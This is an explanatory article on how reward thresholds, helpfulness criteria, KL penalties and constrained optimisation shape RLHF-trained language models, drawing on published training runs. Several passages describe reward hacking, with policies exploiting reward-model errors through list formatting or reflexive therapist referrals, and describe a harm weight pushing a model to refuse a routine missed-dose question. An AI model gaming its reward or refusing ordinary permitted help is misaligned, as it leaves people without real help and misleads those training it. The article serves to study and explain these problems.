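# How the Reward Threshold and the Definition of Helpfulness Shape Models Trained with RLHF

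## What are a reward threshold and a helpfulness criterion?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and Anthropic and Meta, among others, have used RLHF on their chat models.

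A helpfulness criterion is the instruction, rubric or signal that decides which answer counts as more helpful. A reward threshold is a fixed score that has a special role in training, such as a minimum the model has to reach. Every RLHF run has a helpfulness criterion, even if it is unwritten, but many have no explicit threshold and just push the score up.

### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a raw language model, which only continues text, on example conversations until it answers questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score each one with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of current models run many such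 rounds and add other kinds of training, such as training on math problems with checkable solutions.

Suppose a person types, "I forgot my blood pressure tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight?" Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but a rater who compares two replies can usually say which is better. RLHF starts from such choices.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

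$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The function $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance.

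The reward model computes $r$. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. This loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher and close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This does no harm if the aim is just a higher score, but a threshold such as "at least 3 points" has no meaning until someone fixes the zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) makes this point and mentions one way around it, which is to require an improvement over the starting model instead of an absolute score.

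### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and answers $y$ that the policy writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The average difference in logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. If the policy has become four times as likely as the reference model to give some answer,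 the difference for that answer is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.14 points of reward.

This KL penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit these errors. This leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising but real quality no longer improves with it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits how far it can change to increase its reward.

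Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, Lambert reports, but the penalty is not essential. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs for reasoning models that omit it, and treats it as a last-resort hedge. The penalty limits how far a faulty reward can shift the policy but does not correct the reward.

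### A fixed weight or a limit

Developers usually want answers to be harmless as well as helpful, and these goals can conflict. For example, a refusal is often both the safest reply and the least useful. Developers commonly address this by training a cost model, which gives each answer a harm score $c(x,y)$. Higher scores mean more harm, and here a score below zero counts as safe.

The simplest way to combine the two scores is a weighted sum, $r(x,y) - w\,c(x,y)$, where the weight $w$ stays fixed throughout training. Here are three possible replies to the tablet question, with invented scores.

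| Reply | Helpfulness $r$ | Harm $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and says to ask a pharmacist | 1 | −2 |
| Explains what to do about a missed dose and when to ring a pharmacist | 3 | −1 |
| Gives a confident instruction, with no questions and no caveats | 4 | 2 |

The confident instruction has the highest combined score when the weight is below 1/3, the explanation when it is between 1/3 and 2, and the refusal when it is above 2. A weight of 3 therefore rewards the model for refusing to discuss missed tablets, even if the person who chose it didn't intend that.

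Real training runs show something similar. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first well-known constrained method, also trained a 7-billion-parameter model under seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, or of 5 and above, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Judged by GPT-4, weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the constrained method.

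Constrained RLHF turns the decision around. Instead of an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, the developer states an acceptable result for one of them and lets training do as well as it can on the other. Write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for the average over prompts and the policy's answers, and $\mathrm{KL}$ for the divergence from the reference model. The version that puts a cap on harm is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)] \le d$$

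where $d$ is the highest average harm score that the developer will accept. The version that puts a floor under helpfulness is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[s(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] \ge r_{\min}$$

where $s(x,y)$ is a safety score, for instance $-c(x,y)$, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest average helpfulness that will do. The cap on harm is far more common in the literature. Latham and Moharrami name safety with a helpfulness requirement as one use of their floor, although their main case is a minimum level of welfare for a protected group of users.

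On a fixed set of prompts and scores, a developer could get the same policy from a cap on harm or a floor on helpfulness by choosing matching thresholds. The two can produce different policies if, for example, a stronger base model can give useful answers at less risk. Under a cap on harm, training uses that improvement to make the model more helpful, because harm is already at the level the developer set as acceptable. Under a floor on helpfulness, training makes the model safer instead, because it is already as helpful as the developer required.

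Both limits apply to averages. Latham and Moharrami warn that theirs guarantees nothing about any single prompt or response. For the three replies above, if average harm is capped at zero and the KL penalty is ignored, the most helpful policy allowed gives the explanation two times in three and the confident instruction one time in three. Its average harm is exactly zero, but a third of the people who ask still get the reply that the cost model rates as unsafe. Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint to cover every response, then replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version.

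### The Lagrange multiplier

Training algorithms handle a constraint by turning it back into a weight, this time a moving one. For the cap on harm, the policy trains on the score $r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round the algorithm measures the current average harm $\bar{c}$ and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar{c} - d)\big)$$

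with a small step size $\alpha$. While average harm is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harmful answers become more expensive. Once average harm drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again, though never past zero. Implementations vary in the details. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method for models that handle more than text, uses a moving average of the cost model's output and updates the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps the multiplier positive.

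*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two possibilities at the optimum. Either average harm equals the limit, or $\lambda$ is zero because the most helpful policy already meets the limit. A positive $\lambda$ is the amount of helpfulness lost per unit of tightening the limit, for small changes. In the tablet example with a cap of zero, $\lambda$ is 1/3. Lowering the cap from 0 to −0.3 reduces average helpfulness by 0.1 points.

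So training with a constraint also settles on a weight, and a developer who knew the final $\lambda$ could in principle have used it from the start. Chittepu and colleagues do roughly that, finding $\lambda$ by binary search on a small set of prompts and then keeping it fixed while they select among a frozen model's answers. The comparison in *Safe RLHF* therefore calls for some caution. Part of the constrained method's lead over the fixed weights may come from the path that training took, or may exist only because nobody tried a weight of, say, 1.4.

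Adjusting the weight during training can cause problems. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that the policy and the weight, called the multiplier, can circle around the solution without settling. The average over the whole run may then be fine, but the developer releases the last version. An ordinary method may also break the limit during training, though this matters little if only the finished model counts. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes an algorithm meant to guarantee safety during training as well.

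An objective can also use both weights and limits. The general formula in Li and colleagues has a weighted sum of some goals, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and a separate floor and multiplier for each of the other goals.

### Four jobs for a threshold

A threshold can act as a floor, a ceiling, a switch or a point of diminishing value, and the tablet question has a different answer under each.

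A floor rules out policies that are too unhelpful on average. If the floor is 2 and we maximise safety, again ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy under the invented scores refuses half the time and explains half the time. If we raise the floor to 3, the best policy never refuses, even though the medical facts are the same.

A developer can set a ceiling on harm, such as the cap $d$, or on the helpfulness score itself. For example, a developer might notice that the reward model scores confident instructions too highly, and stop training once average helpfulness reaches 3, reasoning that any further points would come from replies that only look better.

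With a switch, the threshold determines which reward applies to an answer. For example, a reply with a harm score above zero might earn nothing, while any other reply earns its helpfulness score. The confident instruction would then get 0, the refusal 1 and the explanation 3. Because the rule applies to each answer separately, good replies to other people cannot make up for a dangerous one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar but softer scheme. A grader gives each response a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and a response with a safety score of zero earns no reward, however helpful it is. A safe but useless response earns little. When a direct answer would be unsafe, the model can still earn a high reward by offering a safe alternative.

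A gentler option is to give helpfulness diminishing value. Suppose each point up to 3 counts in full and each point after that counts for a tenth. The explanation keeps its score of 3, and the confident instruction drops from 4 to 3.1. The instruction is still slightly ahead, but a weight on harm of just over 0.03 is now enough to put the explanation first, compared with 1/3 before.

### Where people choose

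Human choices enter this process in three places: in what raters are told, in which number is set, and in which test declares success.

The instructions raters receive affect which replies they choose. If they are told to prefer the reply that settles the question, some will pick the confident instruction about the tablets. If they are told to prefer the reply a careful pharmacist would approve, more of them will pick the explanation. The reward model learns whichever preference the instructions produce. Dai and colleagues asked raters to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and compared this with a single overall ranking. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on the overall ranking, so they still disagreed on almost a third of the helpfulness judgements when ranking helpfulness separately.

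Someone also has to choose the threshold's value. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls $d$ a "predefined safety threshold" because the algorithm can find $\lambda$ but needs $d$ to be set in advance. The same is true for $r_{\min}$, for the point where a switch flips, and for $\beta$, which determines how far the model may move to meet any of these thresholds.

Whether training is judged a success can depend on who does the judging. Dai and colleagues compared their final model with the one they started from, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model gained 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. With human judges, it gained 364 and 238. Both sets of ratings showed large improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness, but they differed on which had improved more.

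## How are thresholds chosen, and what do the numbers mean?

A developer has to set a zero point for the reward scale before picking a threshold on it. The papers below explain how the zero point was set fairly carefully, but often barely explain how the threshold was picked.

### The missing zero

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change any predicted preference. Neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and shouldn't read its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

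With a threshold, these constants can decide who passes. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two possible answers:

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | −1 |

The developer requires an average score of at least 1. A policy that always gives the worse answer averages 0 and fails. Adding 2 to both of B's scores makes them 2 and 1. The gap between B's answers is still one point, so the old and new scores fit any comparison data equally well. But the policy that always gives the worse answer now averages 1 and passes.

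In symbols, replace $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + b(x)$, where the offset $b(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y) + b(x)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[b(x)]$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because the policy doesn't affect the prompts. It therefore doesn't change which policy scores highest, but it does change how strict a fixed floor is. In the example the average offset is 1, so a floor of 1 on the new scale is equivalent to a floor of 0 on the old one.

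In constrained training, the offset acts through the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the offset has no effect on the policy, because it raises the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. But it changes how large $\lambda$ must be for the policy to meet the reward threshold. The offset can therefore determine how training weighs helpfulness against safety, even though no rater expressed an opinion about it.

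Where zero falls on a trained reward model's scale depends on factors such as its starting weights and the extra terms in its loss. Dai and colleagues, for example, added a small penalty on squared scores in the later rounds of training to make it more stable. For any one prompt, the offset that minimises such a penalty makes the scores average zero. A flexible enough model would then give a prompt with four excellent answers the same average score as a prompt with four terrible ones. Zero would mean something like "typical for this prompt", so it would be a poor threshold for deciding whether an answer is acceptable.

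A similar problem comes up when a system uses the score to block or pass individual answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that an answer is correct, so safety gating needs a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. A developer could build one by collecting labeled answers and fitting a curve from the score to the share of answers that are fine. A single curve works well only if the offsets are similar across prompts. If answers that score 1 are bad for one prompt and good for another, the curve can only give both the same average probability.

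### Measuring from the starting model

The way around this mentioned earlier, a required improvement over the reference model, has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] \ge \Delta$$

The offset now appears in both averages and cancels. If the reference model in the example gives each answer half the time, it averages 0.5 before we change B's scores and 1.5 after. Both times, the policy that always gives the worse answer scores half a point below the reference model, and the policy that always gives the better answer scores half a point above it.

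Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this form for a safety constraint, with a margin by which the trained model has to beat the reference model. It has a further advantage for them, which is that a developer can do without a separate safety model. They train one copy of the language model on safety preferences alone, with a KL penalty. If that copy, $\pi_g$, reaches the optimum, the safety score $g$ that it has implicitly learned is

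$$g(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_g(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone with both models can compute the first term. The second term contains a sum over all possible answers, which is impractical to compute, but the term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it acts as another offset. It cancels out in a relative margin between two answers to the same prompt, whereas applying an absolute floor would require knowing its value.

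Huang and colleagues call the absolute and relative forms mathematically equivalent, while Latham and Moharrami write that the relative form defines a different constraint. Huang and colleagues are right when the scores, the prompts and the reference model stay fixed, because each absolute floor then corresponds to exactly one margin, which is the floor minus the reference model's average score. If any of those things change, that correspondence no longer holds, and Latham and Moharrami are right.

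Requiring an improvement over a reference model can have very different effects from setting an absolute floor, as the tablet question from the previous section shows. A refusal scored 1, the explanation 3 and the confident instruction 4. Suppose a developer requires an improvement of one point. If the reference model always refuses, the new model has to average 2. If the reference model always gives the explanation, the new model has to average 4, which it can do only by giving everyone the confident instruction. An absolute floor of 2 would require an average of 2 in both cases.

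So the relative floor replaces one arbitrary element with another, the quality of the starting model. This is a problem for Latham and Moharrami's main case, a guaranteed minimum of welfare for a protected group of users, because a group that the starting model serves badly could get the promised improvement and still be badly off.

The margin at least has a unit, since a one-point gap between two answers always means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. But an average gain of one point doesn't imply a 73% win rate. If a new model gains four points on half the prompts and loses two on the other half, its average gain is one point, but raters would prefer its answers 98% of the time on the first half and 12% on the second, or about 55% overall. A developer who wants a 73% win rate should therefore measure it directly rather than infer it from the average gain.

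Huang and colleagues tried eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4. The negative margin allowed the model to become less safe than it was at the start. They wanted to see whether a trained model's safety margin matches the one its developer asked for, not which margin the developer should choose.

### Safety labels that fix the zero

Another option is to ask raters a question that has an absolute answer. Dai and colleagues asked theirs to label each response safe or unsafe before ranking responses by harm. They trained their cost model on both the rankings and the labels. Its loss is the usual comparison loss plus a term $-\log \sigma(s\, c(x,y))$ for each response, where $s$ is $+1$ if the label is "unsafe" and $-1$ if it is "safe". The term is close to zero when an unsafe response has a clearly positive cost or a safe response has a clearly negative one.

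They explain this with an imagined response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response unsafe is then the same as saying that it is more harmful than $y_0$:

$$P(y \text{ is more harmful than } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(c(x,y) - c(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(c(x,y)\big)$$

The response $y_0$ is hypothetical, used only to show that the labels, treated as comparisons against a fixed point, fit the same Bradley–Terry model as the rankings. If the costs were perfectly calibrated, a cost of 0 would mean a 50% chance of an "unsafe" label, and a cost of −3 would mean about a 5% chance.

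The safety labels were essential. An ordinary preference model trained only on the harmlessness rankings predicted 69.5% of the rankings correctly, but its scores matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time. Safe and unsafe responses had similar score distributions, so there was no sensible place to set a limit. The first cost model trained on both kinds of data matched 74.5% of the rankings and 95.6% of the labels.

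What this zero means depends on the labelling rule. A response counted as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One category is terrorism and organised crime, and another is controversial topics and politics. If the researchers had dropped the second category, some responses would have changed from unsafe to safe. The zero would then have marked a different boundary between safe and unsafe, although the stated limit would have stayed the same.

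Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, with new data and new reward and cost models each time. They set these limits on average cost:

| Round | Limit on average cost | Agreement of the cost model with the safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 85.9% |

A limit of zero means that the average response has to be on the safe side of the border. The paper doesn't explain why the limit is −3 in later rounds, and it reports no run with any other limit in those rounds. It says only that the limit is there to control the probability of harmful responses. The reason may have been that an average of exactly zero still allows a great many unsafe responses, so it makes sense to set the limit some distance below zero. But the same argument would support −2 or −5.

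A model can have an average cost of −3 and still give unsafe responses more than 5% of the time. If three quarters of its responses cost −6 and the rest cost +6, the average is −3 and a quarter of the responses are unsafe. A cost of −3 may also mean something different in the second round than in the third. The labels set the zero point of each new cost model, but how far apart scores are depends on how predictable the labels and rankings were in that round's data.

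Human labellers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Together with the Elo gains mentioned earlier, this is decent evidence for the whole procedure, but almost no evidence for −3 in particular. Between the first and second rounds, the researchers also changed the prompts, the reference model, the multiplier's starting value and step size, and the weight on a separate loss that keeps the model close to its example conversations.

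### A share of the gain on offer

Latham and Moharrami chose their floor by a rule. In their experiment, the policy maximises a safety score and has to reach a minimum helpfulness score, and they set the minimum at

$$J_{\min} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + 0.7\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{greedy}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)$$

Here "greedy" means always picking the answer with the highest estimated helpfulness. The policy has to close 70% of the gap between the reference model and the greedy policy. In the example with prompts A and B, the reference model averages 0.5 and the greedy policy 1, so the floor is 0.85. If we add 2 to B's scores, the averages become 1.5 and 2 and the floor becomes 1.85, but the same policies meet it. Doubling all the scores wouldn't change which policies meet the floor either, though it could change which ones meet a fixed margin.

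The experiment is small and does not retrain a language model. It uses about 74,000 training examples from a public dataset, each with one prompt and two existing responses. The policy only sets the probability of picking each response. Its starting probabilities are based on the per-token likelihood that Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, assigns to each response. The helpfulness and safety scores come from simple linear models on top of a standard text encoder.

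| Score | Reference policy, training data | Constrained policy, training data | Constrained policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Helpfulness | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Shortfall from the floor | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The floor is −0.6473, which is meaningful only relative to other scores. Working backwards from the table gives a score of about −0.545 for the greedy policy, so the largest available gain is 0.34 points and the required gain is 0.24. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.24 points between two answers corresponds to a 56% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring one. Although the required gain is 70% of what is available, it is small in absolute terms because the two responses in a pair usually had similar estimated scores.

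The policy scores almost exactly at the floor on the training data, which suggests that the floor was binding, and slightly above it on the test data. The researchers calculated the floor from the training data and reused it for the test, and their table has no test score for the reference policy, so we can't tell whether the policy closed 70% of the gap there too. They say that the floor is "not an externally calibrated welfare floor" and that the scores in the table don't measure anyone's true welfare. They don't argue for choosing 70% over 50% or 90%.

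Latham and Moharrami's theory gives a clear reason for one adjustment to the threshold. The learned helpfulness score can differ from the true one by an amount that shrinks with more data. If that error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the developer needs a true average of at least $J_{\min}$, training should aim for $J_{\min} + \varepsilon$ on the learned score. They prove that this works under their assumptions, although their experiment doesn't use it. This is a good argument for how much to raise the threshold when measurements are noisy, but the developer still has to choose $J_{\min}$.

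### Precision and recall

Meta had a different use for a threshold when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. It had a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and needed a rule for which of the two applies. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the rule was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score of a response, both between 0 and 1. The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe response.

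Meta's stated basis for the 0.15 threshold is a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its own safety test set. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that are flagged. So out of 1,000 unsafe responses, the threshold flags 550, along with about 68 safe ones. The other 450 unsafe responses receive the helpfulness model's score unless their prompt is tagged.

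With a cut-off of 0.15, Meta accepted missing many unsafe responses to untagged prompts in return for flagging few safe ones. The tag covers the prompts where trouble is most likely, and a higher cut-off would catch more unsafe responses but also flag more safe ones. Meta's choice may well have been right for a general assistant, but in the passage that sets out the rule, Meta doesn't argue for it or give the precision and recall at any other cut-off.

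Still, we know more about what Meta's 0.15 threshold means than about the numbers in the other examples, because Meta checked how it performs on responses with known labels. That check makes it unimportant where the safety model's zero lies. It applies only to that model and that kind of response, so a retrained safety model, or a policy that writes very different answers, would need a new check. Meta also tested its reward models' scores more generally by having three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and found the models well calibrated overall even though they had been trained on comparisons.

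The switch can make the reward drop sharply when the safety score falls just below the threshold. Meta converted the scores back to an unbounded scale with the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then standardised them. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score is 0.16, its reward before standardisation is the logit of 0.9, which is 2.2. If its safety score is 0.14, its reward is the logit of 0.14, which is −1.8. A difference of 0.02 in the safety score, which could easily be noise, lowers the reward by four points.

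On prompts with a safety tag, the model gets no direct reward for helpfulness. About a tenth of the safety model's training data was helpfulness comparisons, so a useful safe answer may score slightly higher than a bare refusal, but training does little to favor it. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 scheme, described earlier, rewards helpfulness even on sensitive prompts.

### Good enough, compared with what?

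With a point of diminishing value, the developer has to decide what counts as good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define it through a comparison. An answer is good if raters would prefer it to some reference answer with score $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x))$, and the policy trains on its logarithm:

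$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

They derive this from the goal of making the policy write answers as if conditioned on each one being good. Under this formula, $u$ rises more slowly as the reward increases. Three points below the reference answer, $u$ rises at a rate of about 0.95 per point of reward. The rate is 0.5 at the reference answer and about 0.05 three points above it.

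They show why this is useful with an example of two answers, one with a 99% chance of beating the reference answer and the other with a 99.9% chance. People would hardly notice the difference. But training on the raw reward with a KL weight of 1 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

The threshold depends on the choice of reference answer. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that" because they considered a canned refusal harmless enough. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used their reward scores to estimate the 85th percentile, the score that 15% of the model's answers would beat. They wanted the reference to be a good answer that the model could reach, with a score in the range where the reward model should still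 be reliable.

An offset doesn't affect this, because it shifts the answer's score and the percentile by the same amount. But the percentile depends on the starting model. If that model refuses the tablet question nine times out of ten, the 85th percentile of its answers is a refusal, so a refusal becomes the transformation's standard for "good".

Wang and colleagues also tested the log-sigmoid and the reference score separately. Using the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of zero, instead of the score of a reference answer for each prompt, made the model less helpful than using the raw reward. They suggest that a constant has no fixed meaning when each prompt has its own offset, and that nobody can tell whether zero is too low, so that training loses its incentive early, or too high, so that the transformation has no effect. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid left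 the results unchanged, as expected from the earlier argument about offsets. When they combined the log-sigmoid with the reference score, two judge models rated the resulting model better than the one trained on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. It also relied less on tricks that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to see a therapist.

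They combine helpfulness and harmlessness by adding the two transformed scores, so an answer has to be good on both. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each measure, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but with the transformed scores, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

That sum has no explicit weights, but the references still affect how much each goal counts. With a lower reference for harmlessness, the reward for harmlessness levels off sooner and training concentrates on helpfulness. The researchers based their references on the weights that had worked best in the ordinary weighted sum. For picking the best of several samples, equal weights had worked best, so they set both references at the median. For reinforcement learning, the best weight on helpfulness had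 been 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They add that these choices are "likely not optimal".

There are therefore reasons for choosing the 85th percentile, but no proof that it is the right number. A developer could try to locate the proxy point, the reward level beyond which real quality suffers, and put the threshold there. But Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on this approach had to query a ground-truth measure of quality. Developers usually train a reward model because they don't have such a measure that is easy to query.

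### Thresholds under other names

Even a run with no official threshold uses many cut-offs, some of them set before training begins. Dai and colleagues hired labellers only if they agreed with the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time, and about 70 of 200 candidates passed. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch of labels and accepted the batch if they agreed with 90% of those they checked. They justify this 90% bar better than they justify −3. They write that full agreement would be unrealistic and too expensive, and might just train the labellers to share the researchers' biases. Whether a batch passes also depends on how helpfulness is judged. When labellers gave one overall ranking instead of separate ones for helpfulness and harm, agreement with the researchers dropped below 80%, so the average batch would have failed.

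Dai and colleagues typically considered an accuracy above 75% acceptable for their reward and cost models. All the reward models met this threshold. The cost models reached 74.5%, 76.1% and 74.2% at ranking responses by harm, so two of the three fell just short, and the threshold was evidently not strict. All three did much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones.

A cut-off can also be used to filter training data. *Llama 2* reports that for much of the model's training, Meta instead sampled several answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. An offset can't change which answer to a prompt scores highest. If the rule were to keep every answer above a fixed score, an offset alone could make it keep all the answers to one prompt and none to another. The drawback of keeping the best answer is that it goes into the training data even when all the answers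 are bad.

The source of the samples also matters. Meta at first chose only among answers from the latest version of the model, and the third version got worse at writing rhymes. It later added the top answers from all earlier versions to the pool while keeping the same selection rule, and it says this helped considerably.

The KL weight $\beta$ is a softer kind of threshold. Dai and colleagues used 0.1, while Meta used 0.01 for its two smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. We can't conclude that Meta let its models move further from the starting model, because Meta standardised its rewards and Dai and colleagues used a different scale. Doubling both the rewards and $\beta$ leaves the best policy unchanged, so values of $\beta$ are only comparable when the rewards are on the same scale. When Wang and colleagues compared methods at equal distance from the starting model,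 the transformed reward needed a smaller KL weight than the raw one because it levels off.

A developer may therefore prefer to set a KL target, the distance the finished model should have from the reference model, and adjust $\beta$ until training reaches it. A given distance means the same thing whatever the scale of the reward, but how much is too much still depends on the model and the task. In the harmlessness experiments of Wang and colleagues, a model trained on the raw reward gave increasingly similar answers to different questions as the distance grew, and the researchers examined the problem at a KL of about 14.

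Developers then have to decide when to stop training. Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to choose the stopping point. Dai and colleagues compared versions from different points in the same run, looking for one that had trained enough without exploiting errors in the reward model. They screened versions with a small human evaluation and a separate pair of scoring models, and sent only those that seemed good enough to the full evaluation. They don't say what score was good enough. Choosing a stopping point limits how far the reward can rise, just as a numerical limit would, and it may matter more than the numerical limit because it determines which model people get.

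The last kind of cut-off is in the instructions to the judge. Dai and colleagues told GPT-4 to rate helpfulness from 1 to 10 and to go above 5 if a response was accurate, clear, complete, polite and so on. To score higher, a response had to be more engaging and creative. The pass mark for harmlessness was also 5, and to score higher, a model had to try to add "more helpful information" to a response that already met the safety criteria. GPT-4's harmlessness rating therefore measures safety up to the pass mark and, to some extent, helpfulness above it, so a model could raise its rating without becoming any safer.

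Pass marks in an evaluation can also affect how large an improvement looks. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a win for helpfulness if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, and as a win for harmlessness if it beat the 95th. They say they wanted winning to be hard enough to show a gap between the methods. They also report consistent results at other percentiles, suggesting that the gap doesn't depend on the ones they chose. Few of the other numbers in this section are reported with a similar check.

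### The numbers side by side

| Source | Number | Stated reason | Other values tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average cost of at most 0, then −3, then −3 | Zero is the border between safe and unsafe labels; none for −3 | None reported |
| Dai and colleagues | 90% agreement to accept a batch of labels | Full agreement is unrealistic, expensive and may spread the researchers' biases | None reported |
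| Dai and colleagues | 75% accuracy for reward and cost models | None | None reported |
| Huang and colleagues | Safety margins from −1.4 to 5.4 over the reference model | A range for testing whether training hits the margin | Yes, eight |
| Latham and Moharrami | 70% of the estimated gain in helpfulness, or −0.6473 | None for 70% | None reported for this experiment |
| *Llama 2* | Safety score of 0.15 | Precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.55 | None reported alongside it |
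| *Llama 2* | KL weight of 0.01 or 0.005, by model size | Stability and less reward hacking, for having a penalty at all | None reported alongside it |
| Wang and colleagues | 85th percentile as the reference for helpfulness | A good answer, within reach, where the reward model is reliable | A constant of zero, which did worse |
| Wang and colleagues | Median or 75th percentile when combining two rewards | Mirrors the weights that worked best in a weighted sum | One setting for each training method; "likely not optimal" |
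| Wang and colleagues | 85th and 95th percentiles as pass marks in evaluation | Hard enough to show a gap between methods | Yes, with consistent results |

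## Why does the same change in a threshold sometimes matter a lot and sometimes hardly at all?

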